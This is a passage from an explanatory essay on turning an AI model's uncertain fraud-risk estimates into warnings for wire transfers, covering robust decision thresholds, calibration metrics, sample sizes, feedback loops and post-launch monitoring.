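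The midpoint argument also settles the choice between tied thresholds. With α at six points, every threshold from 0% to 3% has the same worst regret of $180, even though a threshold of 0% means warning everybody firmly. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that such ties are common when the evidence doesn't determine a treatment's benefit, and that equally good rules can lead to different actions on the same data. The highest tied threshold, 3%, is the sensible choice here. For a stated 1%, the range is 0% to 7%, so a note risks a regret of $100, compared with $180 for a firm warning.

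### A limit on the average error

The expected calibration error (ECE) is a weaker guarantee than the MCE because it limits only the average gap. A small group of cases can have a very large error. For thresholds up to 50%, Rothblum and Yona's robust threshold is still t as long as the limit on the ECE is no more than t, and after that it is:

robust threshold = 1 + α − α/t, or 0% if this is negative

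The threshold for a firm warning on the $8,000 transfer drops from 4.5% to 0% as α rises from 4.5 points to about 4.7. An extreme case shows why. Suppose an assistant states 0% for 4.7% of all transfers, all of them frauds, and is exactly right about the rest. Its ECE is 4.7 points. The victims get a note, but a firm warning would have saved them $3,820 each, or an average of $180 over all transfers. Warning everybody firmly can't waste more than an average of $180 per transfer, so it is the safer policy for any larger error.

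This is also why the proof for the ECE has to cover assistants that state two different numbers. In the worst case, the assistant badly misjudges one group of users, and the other users only lower the average error.

### When severity alone is enough

The robust rule therefore becomes the severity-only rule when the true risk can differ from the stated one by at least twice the threshold. The stated probability should then not affect whether the assistant gives a firm warning. Because the threshold falls as the possible loss rises, this happens at a smaller possible error for large transfers.

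| Transfer | Usual threshold for a firm warning | Always warn firmly from an MCE of | Always warn firmly from an ECE of |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 18% | 36 points | 22 points |
| $8,000 | 4.5% | 9 points | 4.7 points |
| $20,000 | 1.8% | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |
| $80,000 | 0.45% | 0.9 points | 0.45 points |

On the quiz questions of Confidence Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 6.9 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 34.4. If their errors about fraud were as large, the robust rule would give every user a firm warning at $8,000, whichever model was used. At $2,000, Claude's stated probability could be used without adjustment, but Flash-Lite's would be of no use.

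For small losses, the rule is reversed. On a $400 transfer, a firm warning is worthwhile only when the risk is above 90%, and because this threshold is so high, it rises as the possible error grows. The two formulas are mirrored at the top of the scale, so the assistant should never warn firmly about this transfer once the MCE reaches 20 points or the ECE reaches about 11 points. An unreliable probability is therefore not a general reason for stronger warnings.

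Dominitz and Manski also cover the case in which the decision maker knows nothing about the risk. The range is 0% to 100%, the midpoint is 50%, and the aggressive treatment is right whenever the threshold is below 50%. For wire transfers, that means a firm warning above $720 and a note below it, the same cut-off a developer would use if they believed half of all sellers were frauds.

### The test on brain injuries

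Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on data from two clinical trials with 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. A simple statistical model, trained on a random 80% of the patients, predicted who would die. It was well calibrated on the rest, and about 80% of the time it ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived.

In the first test, each formula used the model's actual calibration error on the test patients, across 100 random splits of the data. The ECE formula did slightly better than the usual threshold, as one would expect with a model this good. The MCE formula often did worse. Few patients had a high predicted risk, so the largest gap tended to occur among them, and the formula then discounted the model's predictions at low risks too, where they were useful. A developer with an unreliable estimate for one rare kind of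 case would face the same problem.

The remaining tests used the ECE formula with an assumed error of 5, 10 or 20 points. When the model learned from only a small part of the data, the robust thresholds did better than the usual ones, averaged over all possible treatment thresholds. With more training data, assuming 20 points lost much of the model's benefit. Under the formula, the doctor would then treat everybody whenever the usual threshold was below about 17%, although the full model was useful for thresholds from 10% to 40%.

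The most relevant result for assistants concerns patients who had hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, before or at admission. The model's inputs didn't include hypoxia, and its predictions were much worse calibrated for these patients. At some thresholds, doctors who relied on the model would have done worse for them than if they had treated everybody or nobody. Assuming an error of 20 points in its predictions removed almost all of this harm.

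The experiment doesn't show how to choose α in advance. The same 20 points that protected patients with hypoxia were too many for a well-trained model on ordinary patients, and the comparison of the two formulas used the correct error, calculated from the test patients themselves. The experiment also tested a statistical model on a single kind of injury, so it is a check that the formulas can help, not evidence about language models.

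### Trusting a forecast that is right where the decision changes

Instead of a limit on the size of the error, a developer might know that the assistant's probabilities are right on average within certain groups. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) studied how to act on such partial knowledge in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*. They describe it as a list of tests that the forecast passes. Each test gives every stated probability a weight, and the forecast passes if its weighted errors average zero.

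The robust policy picks the actions with the best worst-case result across all true frequencies consistent with the list. If the list contains every possible test, the forecast is fully calibrated and the policy uses it as the true frequency. If the list is empty, the policy ignores the forecast and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. For an $8,000 transfer, that action is the firm warning, which leaves a fraud victim $1,800 worse off, compared with $5,620 with a note and $8,000 with silence.

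One might expect the policy to move gradually from one extreme to the other as the list grows. Kiyani and colleagues found a sharp change instead. The forecast only has to be right on average among the cases that lead to each action, a property called decision calibration. The assistant would have to pass three tests for the $8,000 transfer:

- among transfers with a stated risk below 0.83%, which get silence, the average stated risk equals the fraud rate;
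- the same holds between 0.83% and 4.5%, where users get a note;
- the same holds above 4.5%, where they get a firm warning.

If it passes all three, acting on the stated probability is the best policy in the worst-case sense, and further tests don't change that.

*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) contains a short proof of a similar result, and the same reasoning works here. Each note costs $20 plus $5,600 times the risk, so the total cost of the notes depends only on the average risk of the people who get them. Decision calibration fixes that average, and it does the same for the other two warnings. Trusting the forecast therefore costs exactly what the developer expects, whichever of the possible frequencies is true. One possibility is that every stated probability is exactly right, and in that case no other policy can beat trusting them. The worst case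 of any other policy is therefore at least as bad.

This guarantee covers only the total cost, so individual groups can still get the wrong warning. Suppose 1,000 users get a note. The assistant states a 2% risk for 900 of them, whose true risk is 1%, and a 4% risk for the other 100, whose true risk is 13%. The average stated risk and the fraud rate are both 2.2%, so the assistant passes the test, and the notes cost $143 per user as expected. But a firm warning would have saved the 100 users $340 each.

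Rothblum and Yona's measure, regret, can lead to a different policy in the same situation. A firm warning to those 100 users costs only $20 each if the 4% is right, so a developer who wants to limit regret might well give it. The two measures also lead to different policies when the forecast is worthless. If the recipient of a $400 transfer is certainly a fraudster, a firm warning costs $280 and a note costs $300, so a policy that minimizes the worst cost gives everybody a firm warning to save $20. A policy that minimizes the worst regret gives a note, because a firm warning about an honest seller wastes $180 more. Regret seems the better measure for warnings, since most people are in no danger and regret includes the cost of warning them needlessly.

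If the assistant isn't decision calibrated, the robust policy can still use weaker calibration tests. Many correction methods sort stated probabilities into groups and make each group right on average. Kiyani and colleagues show that the best policy then bases the decision on the group's average and ignores differences within the group. If the only known fact is that 2% of transfers with a stated risk below 10% are frauds, every transfer in that group should get a note, whether the assistant states 1% or 9%.

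Researchers tested a robust policy on two datasets, using a small neural network. One dataset was for deciding how many bicycles and staff a rental scheme should provide for the next day's riders, and the other was for deciding how much to invest in housing. The weak guarantee came from the usual training method, which leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the forecasts. Higher scores are better.

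| | Trusting the forecast | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bicycles, worst case for trusting | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Housing, ordinary test data | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Housing, worst case for trusting | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The robust policy performed 2% to 4% worse in ordinary conditions and 5% to 7% better in the worst case. However, the researchers constructed the worst cases by altering the outcomes as far as the guarantee allowed. The results confirm that the mathematics works, but real changes in the data may be milder or may break the guarantee.

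Decision calibration is attractive for warnings because it needs three averages instead of a whole curve. But it is specific to a set of thresholds, so users who send $20,000, whose thresholds are 0.33% and 1.8%, need three tests of their own. Kiyani and colleagues prove that one forecast can serve many decisions if it passes the tests for all of them. An assistant whose users could have any sum at stake needs something close to full calibration. The conference version of the paper (Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) also discusses forecasts that pass the tests only approximately, as any real assistant's would.

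### Three warnings and changing costs

Rothblum and Yona's formulas cover a choice between two actions, while the assistant has three. This makes little difference for the firm warning. If the true risk is 0%, the right choice is silence, so a firm warning wastes $200 instead of $180. With that change, the threshold for a firm warning is 3.5% for an error of six points and 1.5% for an error of eight. If the error is 9.5 points or more, everybody gets a firm warning.

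The robust rule excludes silence at a much smaller error than the formulas for the firm warning suggest. A note is better than silence when the risk is above 0.83%, so an MCE of 1.67 points is enough to rule out silence for every $8,000 transfer. Few developers could guarantee a smaller one, so in practice an assistant that follows the rule will always mention the danger when it handles sums like this.

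The costs are a more serious difficulty because the formulas treat them as known and fixed. If false alarms led users to ignore firm warnings until those warnings prevented only half of the losses, the threshold for a firm warning would rise to 11.25%. An error of nine points would then be too small to change the threshold, and the assistant should use its stated probability without adjustment. But users would then see far fewer firm warnings and might start to heed them again, which would bring the threshold back down. Choosing a better α can't solve this problem, because the costs have to be those that would result from the warning policy itself.

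Dominitz and Manski note that the costs and benefits of a treatment are often uncertain too, and that much of their analysis applies to that case with small changes. For the transfer, if the threshold could be anywhere from 4.5% to 11.25%, even an exactly correct estimate of 7% would warrant a firm warning at the low end of that range and a note at the high end.

### Where the limit comes from

The formulas turn a limit on the error into a warning, but they don't supply the limit. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes perfect calibration as an ideal that real predictors can't be expected to reach, and treats estimating the error from a sample as a separate problem. An error measured on past cases also has to hold for new ones. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can guarantee calibration on a new topic without outcomes from that topic, and their proof applies to α as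 well. A developer who has no outcomes for rental deposits can assume a limit of nine points there but can't establish it.

The limit should also hold for each group of users, as the hypoxia result suggests. The published version of Rothblum and Yona (2023) focuses on this requirement and assumes a limit on the error within each demographic group. An assistant might have an ECE of three points over all transfers but 15 points for elderly users, whom fraudsters may target. If it used the overall figure, it would keep the threshold for the $8,000 transfer at 4.5%, but if it used the figure for elderly users, it would give everyone in that group a firm warning.

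Setting the limit too high can also cause problems. A developer who assumes an error of up to nine points for the $8,000 transfer, just to be safe, ends up with the severity-only rule and all its false alarms.

### A worst case that is unlikely

With two warnings to choose from, the midpoint rule gives the same weight to both ends of the range, however unlikely one of them is. Suppose a stated 3% could mean anything from 0% to 12%, but the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 12%. The midpoint is 6%, so the robust rule leads to a firm warning. But the average risk is 2.1%, and at that risk a note costs $96 less than a firm warning. This developer has a reason to use the discounted rule, which acts on the average.

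The opposing view is that the developer lacks those beliefs. If the 90% is a guess, a rule that doesn't depend on it is safer. Much then depends on whose interests the caution serves. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) discuss a related method that gives a decision maker a set of possible answers instead of probabilities. They note that acting for the worst case suits cautious people and may not fit a particular decision. They also warn that people misread guarantees that hold on average as promises about the case in front of them. For example, even with an MCE of two points, a user whose stated risk is 3% may be dealing with a thief.

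Manski showed in 2009 that splitting people between two treatments can reduce the worst-case regret below that of giving everyone the same treatment. If the true risk is between 0% and 9%, the assistant could give half of the users a firm warning and the other half a note. The average regret would then be at most $90 per user, compared with at most $180 if all users got the same warning. Comparing the two groups afterwards would also show how well each warning works. But the assistant would be giving different advice to people in identical situations, and a victim who happened to get the note could fairly object. Dominitz and Manski consider only rules that treat similar people alike.

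Their computations show that a little background knowledge can greatly reduce the worst regret. They considered a treatment that is worthwhile only above an 80% risk and a population in which the risk depends on one characteristic with four possible values. Doctors predicted the risk with a model of the wrong shape, fitted to unlimited data. On a scale where 1 is perfect health and 0 is as bad as death, ignoring the data gave a worst regret of 0.20. A straight-line model with the threshold raised to 90% did slightly better, at 0.15. An S-shaped model of the kind common in medicine had a worst regret of 0.40, twice that of ignoring the data, even with the best threshold they tried. When they added the assumption that the risk never falls as the characteristic rises, the worst regret of such models was often close to zero with a suitable threshold.

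For an assistant, the most useful extra fact may be the overall fraud rate. Rothblum and Yona point out that their worst case ranges over every possible population, and that a decision maker who knows how often the model states each probability could do better. A developer can count how often it does. Suppose bank records show that 1% of all transfers are frauds, and the assistant states about 3% for one transfer in five. Even if all the frauds were in that group, its fraud rate would be only 5%. The true risk is therefore between 0% and 5%, the midpoint is 2.5%, and the right warning is a note. With an assumed error of nine points and no base rate, the same stated 3% would have led to a firm warning.

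## What evidence would justify each rule

Each rule depends on a claim about the assistant's errors, which a developer can test by recording what the assistant states and what happens afterwards. The table lists each claim and the number of cases needed to test it for the $8,000 transfer. The counts assume 95% confidence and, for tests that must detect a difference, an 80% chance of detecting it.

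| Rule | What the developer has to show | Cases for the $8,000 transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted | Near 0.83% and 4.5%, harm is about as frequent as the assistant states, in cases that users actually bring | About 1,120 with a stated 3%, and about 360 without harm among those that get no warning |
| Discounted | The error keeps the same shape over time, in the model version now in use | About 240 from each period, to notice that a stated 3% has gone from meaning 3% to meaning 9% |
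| Robust | The error stays within a limit that the developer has reason to believe | About 125 with a stated 3%, for a limit of about five points |
| Severity-only | The error is too large for the number to help, and the base rate is above the threshold for a firm warning | About 170 to show that a base rate of 9% is above 4.5%, and more to show that the number doesn't help |
| No firm warning for anyone | The number carries no information, and the base rate is below the threshold | About 1,040 to show that a base rate of 3% is below 4.5% |

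The last row is there because developers could mistake a useless estimate for a reason to warn firmly. If the stated probability doesn't help identify frauds, the system should give every user a note where 3% of such sellers are frauds, and say nothing to anyone where 0.5% are.

The developer can test whether the confidence estimate helps by taking cases that were not used to fit any correction and adding up the harm users would have suffered if the assistant had followed its corrected estimate. If giving everyone the best single warning would have caused no more harm, the estimate isn't worth using.

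### How many cases the tests take

To estimate a rate p to within a margin d at 95% confidence, a developer needs about this many cases with the same stated probability:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a 3% rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 1,120 cases (3.84 × 0.0291 / 0.0001). A margin of three points takes about 125.

The formula is too optimistic for the smaller sample. At a 3% fraud rate, the developer should expect about four frauds in 125 transfers, and four frauds are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.9% to 8.0%. That range includes the 4.5% threshold, so the sample can't show that a note is the right choice. With 34 frauds in 1,120 transfers, the range is 2.1% to 4.2%, which is entirely below the threshold, so a note is right.

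The robust rule can use the smaller sample because it needs only the ends of the range. The midpoint of 0.9% and 8.0% is just under 4.5%, so the user gets a note. But a fifth fraud among the 125 would have raised the midpoint to 5.2%, and the user would have gotten a firm warning, so with this little data the choice of warning depends partly on luck.

Silence is right only if the fraud rate is below 0.83%. If the true rate were 0.83%, the chance of seeing no fraud in n transfers would be (1 − 0.0083)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 360 transfers. Justifying silence at that level therefore takes about 360 transfers with no fraud, or about 570 with one. Even when silence is right, the 360-transfer test will often fail to show it, since at a true rate of 0.5% the chance of seeing no fraud in 360 transfers is only 16%.

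As the possible loss rises, the probability of harm must be lower for the system to skip a warning, so skipping warnings about the most severe harms requires the most evidence. Showing that it is safe to skip one takes about 17 harm-free cases for a $400 transfer and about 3,600 for an $80,000 transfer.

Shen turned counts like these into a guarantee called certified deferral. The system answers a question itself if its corrected confidence is above a cut-off, and otherwise passes it to a person. For each possible cut-off, the method counts the wrong answers above it in a record of 200 questions and calculates the highest error rate consistent with that count. Because the developer picks the cut-off after seeing the results, the method divides the allowed 5% chance of a wrong guarantee among all the possible cut-offs.

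The method certified three of 22 combinations of model and question set with a maximum error rate of 20%, and none with a maximum of 10%. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger assistants might pass more often.

In the wire transfer example, an assistant could likewise need a certificate before it leaves out a firm warning. With 20 candidate cut-offs and no fraud in 200 transfers, the highest fraud rate consistent with the data is 3.0%. That is low enough to certify a note instead of a firm warning, but not to certify giving no warning at all. Certifying no warning would take about 720 transfers without fraud, compared with 360 if there were only one candidate cut-off.

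A certificate holds only for cases like those in the record. When Shen applied cut-offs chosen on science questions to questions about common misconceptions, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. The discounted rule has the same weakness. Using one temperature for all of Shen's models and questions left an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 15.7 points, and using a separate one for each question set left 15.5. Using a separate one for each model on each set lowered the error to 7.2 points.

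### Why suitable cases are scarce

If an assistant states 3% for one transfer in ten, a developer has to follow 11,200 transfers to collect 1,120 with that estimate. Users seldom report how a purchase went, so the developer never learns most of those outcomes.

Benchmarks avoid this problem by using questions with known answers, but harms are usually far more common in them than in real use. Suppose half of the sellers in a test set are frauds and the assistant is perfectly calibrated on it. In a real market where only 1% of sellers are frauds, the odds implied by its estimates are 99 times too high, and a seller it rates at 80% has a true risk of 3.9%. A developer who knows both base rates can correct for this if the frauds in the test look like real ones. Real users also leave out details that a test question would include.

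Estimates that are calibrated on average can still be wrong for subgroups, as in the earlier example where thieves preferred large transfers. Checking each subgroup requires more data. Three warnings and four groups of users give 12 rates to check, which takes 13,440 cases at 1,120 cases per rate.

Running so many tests also produces false alarms. Valentin (2026) calculates in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* that if ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good model, the model will fail at least one of them about 40% of the time. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 12 rates, each would then need about 2,400 cases, or nearly 29,000 in all.

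### Warnings that work hide the harm

Suppose a developer's record shows that a stated 3% risk is really 9%, so the assistant gives a firm warning to 1,000 users with a stated 3% risk. The warning prevents 80% of the losses, so about 18 users lose their money instead of 90. If the developer then refits the correction to the new outcomes, a stated 3% appears to mean 1.8%, and the assistant goes back to giving notes. Notes prevent only 30% of the losses, so 63 of the next 1,000 users lose their money, and the next refit brings back the firm warning. The assistant keeps switching between the two, and each round of notes costs users an average of $180 more per transfer than firm warnings would.

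Hospitals face the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. *Treatment use in prognostic model research* adds that a model built from patients who had already received the treatment will underestimate the risk of going without it.

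Effective warnings can also make a correct risk ranking look wrong. Suppose that, without warnings, 9% of one group of users would lose money and 3% of another would. If firm warnings cut the first group's rate to 1.8% and notes cut the second's to 2.1%, the second group will lose money more often, even though the assistant correctly ranked it as lower risk.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. If nobody received a treatment before and a model now directs it to high-risk patients, a drop in discrimination means that the treatment helps, and a rise means that it harms. They also prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after launch has changed nothing that matters. Either patients get the same treatment as before, or the treatment has no effect on those whose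 care changed. The proof covers a simple case with one yes-or-no characteristic and a history of treating everybody or nobody, but the lesson applies to warnings. If 9% of users still lose their money after a firm warning about a 9% risk, the warning achieved nothing.

A developer who knows how well a warning works can calculate what the risk would be without it. If losses are 1.8% after a warning that prevents 80% of them, the risk without the warning is 9%. But if the warning really prevents only 60%, losses will be 3.6%, and a developer who still assumes 80% will calculate a risk of 18%, twice the true figure.

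Randomly assigning users to different warnings would measure the warnings' effects directly. van Amsterdam and colleagues call a trial that randomizes which caregivers can use a model the best test of its safety. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials are the gold standard, but warn that they are expensive, sometimes unethical, and slow enough for the model to be out of date by the end.

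Some warnings are easier to evaluate because the danger can be checked even if the user avoids it. If a warning stops a user from paying a seller, another customer's report can still show whether the seller was a thief. A hospital test can show whether a patient who followed an urgent warning really had the condition. Developers should therefore record whether the danger was real, and not only whether the user came to harm.

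### Measuring the error without a misleading ECE

Even with good data, the ECE can make a perfectly calibrated assistant look unreliable. Suppose the assistant states 3% and exactly 3% of those sellers are frauds in the long run. A group of 100 transfers usually won't contain exactly three frauds, and the average gap from chance alone is 1.3 points. With groups of 25, it is 2.8 points. The ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction, so chance gaps don't cancel out. *V-ECE* (2026) makes the general point that the usual estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. Under the robust rule, a measured error of 2.8 points would rule out silence for every $8,000 transfer, even though the assistant's estimates were perfectly calibrated.

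Large groups can instead lower the ECE. Pooling all 1,000 invented transfers, for example, cut it from 4.2 points to 0.2. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the estimate can be too high or too low when data are limited, and that using more groups doesn't always help.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, explain that no method can always measure calibration accurately if the probabilities can take any value in a range. Each exact value may then occur only once, so nobody can count how often harm follows it. For any method, there is a population on which its average estimate is wrong by a fixed amount, however large the sample. This result does not apply to an assistant that states whole percentages, because it has only 101 possible values. Counting the harms at each value still takes many cases.

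Chatterjee and Barber propose rankECE as a substitute. It sorts the cases by stated probability, multiplies each case's error (the outcome, 1 or 0, minus the stated probability) by the error of the next case, and averages the products. If the assistant is calibrated, the errors of neighbouring cases are unrelated, and the products average zero. If it states 3% when the true rate is 9%, neighbouring cases share the same six-point gap, and the products average 0.06², or 0.0036. On average, the result never exceeds the true mean squared gap, so chance no longer inflates the measured error of a well-calibrated assistant.

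The measure is a good check on the whole scale but a poor one at a threshold, because it is less suited to detecting small gaps. If the true rate is 4.5% when the assistant states 3%, the products average only 0.0002, while chance moves the result by about 0.0009 in a sample of 1,120 transfers. Counting the frauds among the same transfers would usually reveal the difference, since there would be about 50 instead of the 34 expected at 3%.

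Other measures keep more of the information that a warning rule needs. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes the cutoff calibration error, which checks calibration over intervals of the scale. In the 1,000 invented transfers used earlier, the worst interval is 0% to 3%, which contains 33 frauds where the stated probabilities imply 11. The error is 22 in 1,000 transfers, or 2.2 points. Rossellini and colleagues show that a developer can estimate this measure from a sample and that a low value limits the harm to decisions. According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), this limit holds only for monotone responses, which here means that a higher number never leads to a weaker warning. All the rules that use the stated probability meet that condition.

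Simeone recommends plotting the running total of outcomes minus stated probabilities, with the cases in order of stated probability. A flat line means good calibration, and a steep stretch shows where the stated probabilities are wrong. For the 1,000 transfers, the line rises by 16 over the 800 with a stated 1%, rises by 6 over the 100 with a stated 3%, and falls by 20 over the 100 with a stated 90%. The assistant gives the wrong warning at 3%, where the line is three times as steep as at 1%.

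Someone still has to decide whether a score is good enough. Valentin therefore builds pass-or-fail tests with a margin for errors too small to matter. Without that margin, any real assistant would fail a test with a very large sample because of a trivial gap. In the wire transfer case, the thresholds set the margin, so a stated 3% may be up to 1.5 points too low or 2.2 points too high before the warning should change.

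Valentin also recommends one-sided tests that fail a system for overconfidence but accept excessive caution. That is sensible for a robot near a cliff, but an assistant that overstates risks will give needless firm warnings, which users may learn to ignore. A test for an assistant should therefore limit both overconfidence and excessive caution.

### Guarantees and monitoring after launch

Conformal prediction can provide a guarantee without a calibrated model. It gives a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, as long as new cases resemble the recorded ones. For rare harms, this guarantee can be useless. If 3% of sellers are frauds, an assistant that always answers "honest" is right 97% of the time, so it meets the 95% target but misses every fraud. A useful guarantee would have to limit the share of frauds that the assistant misses, and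 a developer would need a collection of known frauds to establish it.

A one-time calibration check also goes out of date. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how the calibration of medical models changes over time as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. For an assistant, the frauds change, and the developer also changes the model.

Repeating the same test every day doesn't solve this. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) notes that a daily check with a 5% chance of a false alarm will almost certainly raise one within a year, even if nothing has changed. The alternative is a test that works like a bet and remains valid however often the developer checks it.

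Suppose the developer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that fraud now occurs in 9% of the transfers where the system states a 3% risk. After each such transfer, the stake triples if the seller was a fraud and shrinks by about 6% if not. If the rate is still 3%, the bet is fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, no matter how long the developer keeps watching. If the rate has risen to 9%, the stake reaches $20 after about 80 such transfers on average.

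Farran's own monitor doesn't require anyone to specify the form of the change in advance. It raises an alarm when the relation between forecasts and outcomes shifts, but not when errors stay the same. That suits the discounted rule, which can correct a constant error but not a changing one. Farran tested the monitor on artificial data with a neural network that predicted a quantity. It detected changes about as often as the strongest existing methods, but took much longer to detect a change that affected only part of the inputs. It has not been tested on an assistant's stated risks.

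A monitor can also track losses directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that sounds an alarm only when the average loss since launch is too far above a benchmark. Such a monitor ignores calibration errors that don't harm users. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) explains that the standard version of this test needs a steady supply of cases with known outcomes.

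Users heeding warnings is less of a problem for monitoring than for calibration, because the developer can compare recent losses after notes with earlier ones. Those losses may rise because the assistant's estimates have become worse, but they will also rise if users start to ignore the notes. Either cause is a reason to measure again, and the developer can tell them apart by checking whether the sellers were really frauds.

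### What people do after an assistant's advice

All four rules also depend on how well the warnings work. The running example assumes that a note prevents 30% of the losses and a firm warning prevents 80%, but few studies have measured anything similar for an assistant.

In a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Actual behaviour may be harder to change. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people making a decision about generosity, with real stakes, to discuss it with a chatbot, discuss it with another participant, or get no advice. Neither kind of conversation changed what people did. Generosity is a matter of values, so a warning about a thief might have more effect.

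*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a study of warnings. The researchers gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool for two weeks. The tool used a language model to check each exchange for problems such as overconfidence or flattery, and showed a small flag that users could click for details. Nearly all participants said they were more aware of the risks afterward, but the researchers found no clear change in how they used chatbots. These flags resemble notes, and they warned about the chatbot rather than about a user's plan. Still, if a firm warning about a seller prevented no more losses than a note, it would never be worth its extra drawbacks.

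Follow-up questions can fill part of this gap. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) repeatedly surveyed a small group of people about what they had asked an assistant, whether they acted on the answer, and what happened afterwards. It also collected their browsing data, which showed, for example, that one participant read several research papers after discussing a school project. Similar questions a month after a payment would reveal some losses that users never report, although people who were cheated may be less willing to answer.

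### One evaluation from start to finish

An online marketplace would be a good place to test an assistant's fraud warnings because it keeps the listing, the messages between buyer and seller, and the payment record, and later receives any disputes. The following numbers are invented.

Before looking at any outcomes, the developer chooses the kind of case (first payments of about $8,000 to private sellers), the model version, the wording of the question and the result that would support each rule. The developer then draws 12,000 past purchases at random, half from one six-month period and half from the next, all made before the marketplace offered an assistant. The most recent purchases should be old enough for any disputes to have surfaced.

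The assistant sees only what the buyer could see when paying, because a complaint the victim wrote later would give away the answer. It states the probability of fraud as a whole percentage. No assistant advised these buyers, so its warnings can't have kept any frauds out of the data by preventing them. Warnings from the buyers' banks may have stopped some payments, so the sample should include abandoned purchases where reports from other customers show whether the seller was a fraud.

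Suppose the assistant states 0% for 6,000 purchases and 20 of them are frauds. The true rate is then almost certainly below 0.5%, and silence is right. It states 2% to 4% for another 1,200, with 600 in each period. The results for these purchases could point to different rules:

| Frauds in the first period | Frauds in the second period | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 600 (3%) | 18 of 600 (3%) | Confidence-weighted rule: a note |
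| 42 of 600 (7%) | 42 of 600 (7%) | Discounted rule: correct 3% to 7% and warn firmly |
| 48 of 600 (8%) | 18 of 600 (3%) | Robust rule: warn firmly above a stated 1.5% |

In the last row, the error changed between the periods, so a correction based on the first would be wrong in the second. After allowing for chance, the 8% could be as high as 10.5%, which is 7.5 points above the stated 3%. Setting the limit on the error at 7.5 points gives the robust threshold of 1.5%. If the fraud rate were instead about the same whatever the assistant stated, its estimates would carry no information, and every buyer should get a firm warning if the rate were about 7% or a note if it were about 2%.

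The replay can't show how buyers respond to warnings, so a live trial comes next. For buyers whose corrected risk is close to 4.5%, the developer randomly assigns either a note or a firm warning. The two have the same expected cost at that risk, so the developer isn't knowingly giving either group worse advice. If the assumed effects are right, 3.15% of those who get notes and 0.9% of those who get firm warnings will lose their money, and about 610 buyers in each group are enough to detect the difference. The trial also counts how many honest sales the firm warnings stop. Each buyer should get the same kind of warning for several months so the developer can see whether people begin to ignore it.

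After launch, the developer monitors losses separately for each warning. Before a new model version goes live, the developer can have it estimate probabilities for the same 12,000 purchases, whose outcomes are already known. The collection needs new purchases every few months because frauds change and because repeatedly adjusting the assistant to the same cases will eventually overfit it to them.

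The live trial should also record the assistant's stated probabilities, because its calibration could be worse than in the replay. A buyer's two-sentence description of a seller gives the assistant much less information than the full messages in the replay.
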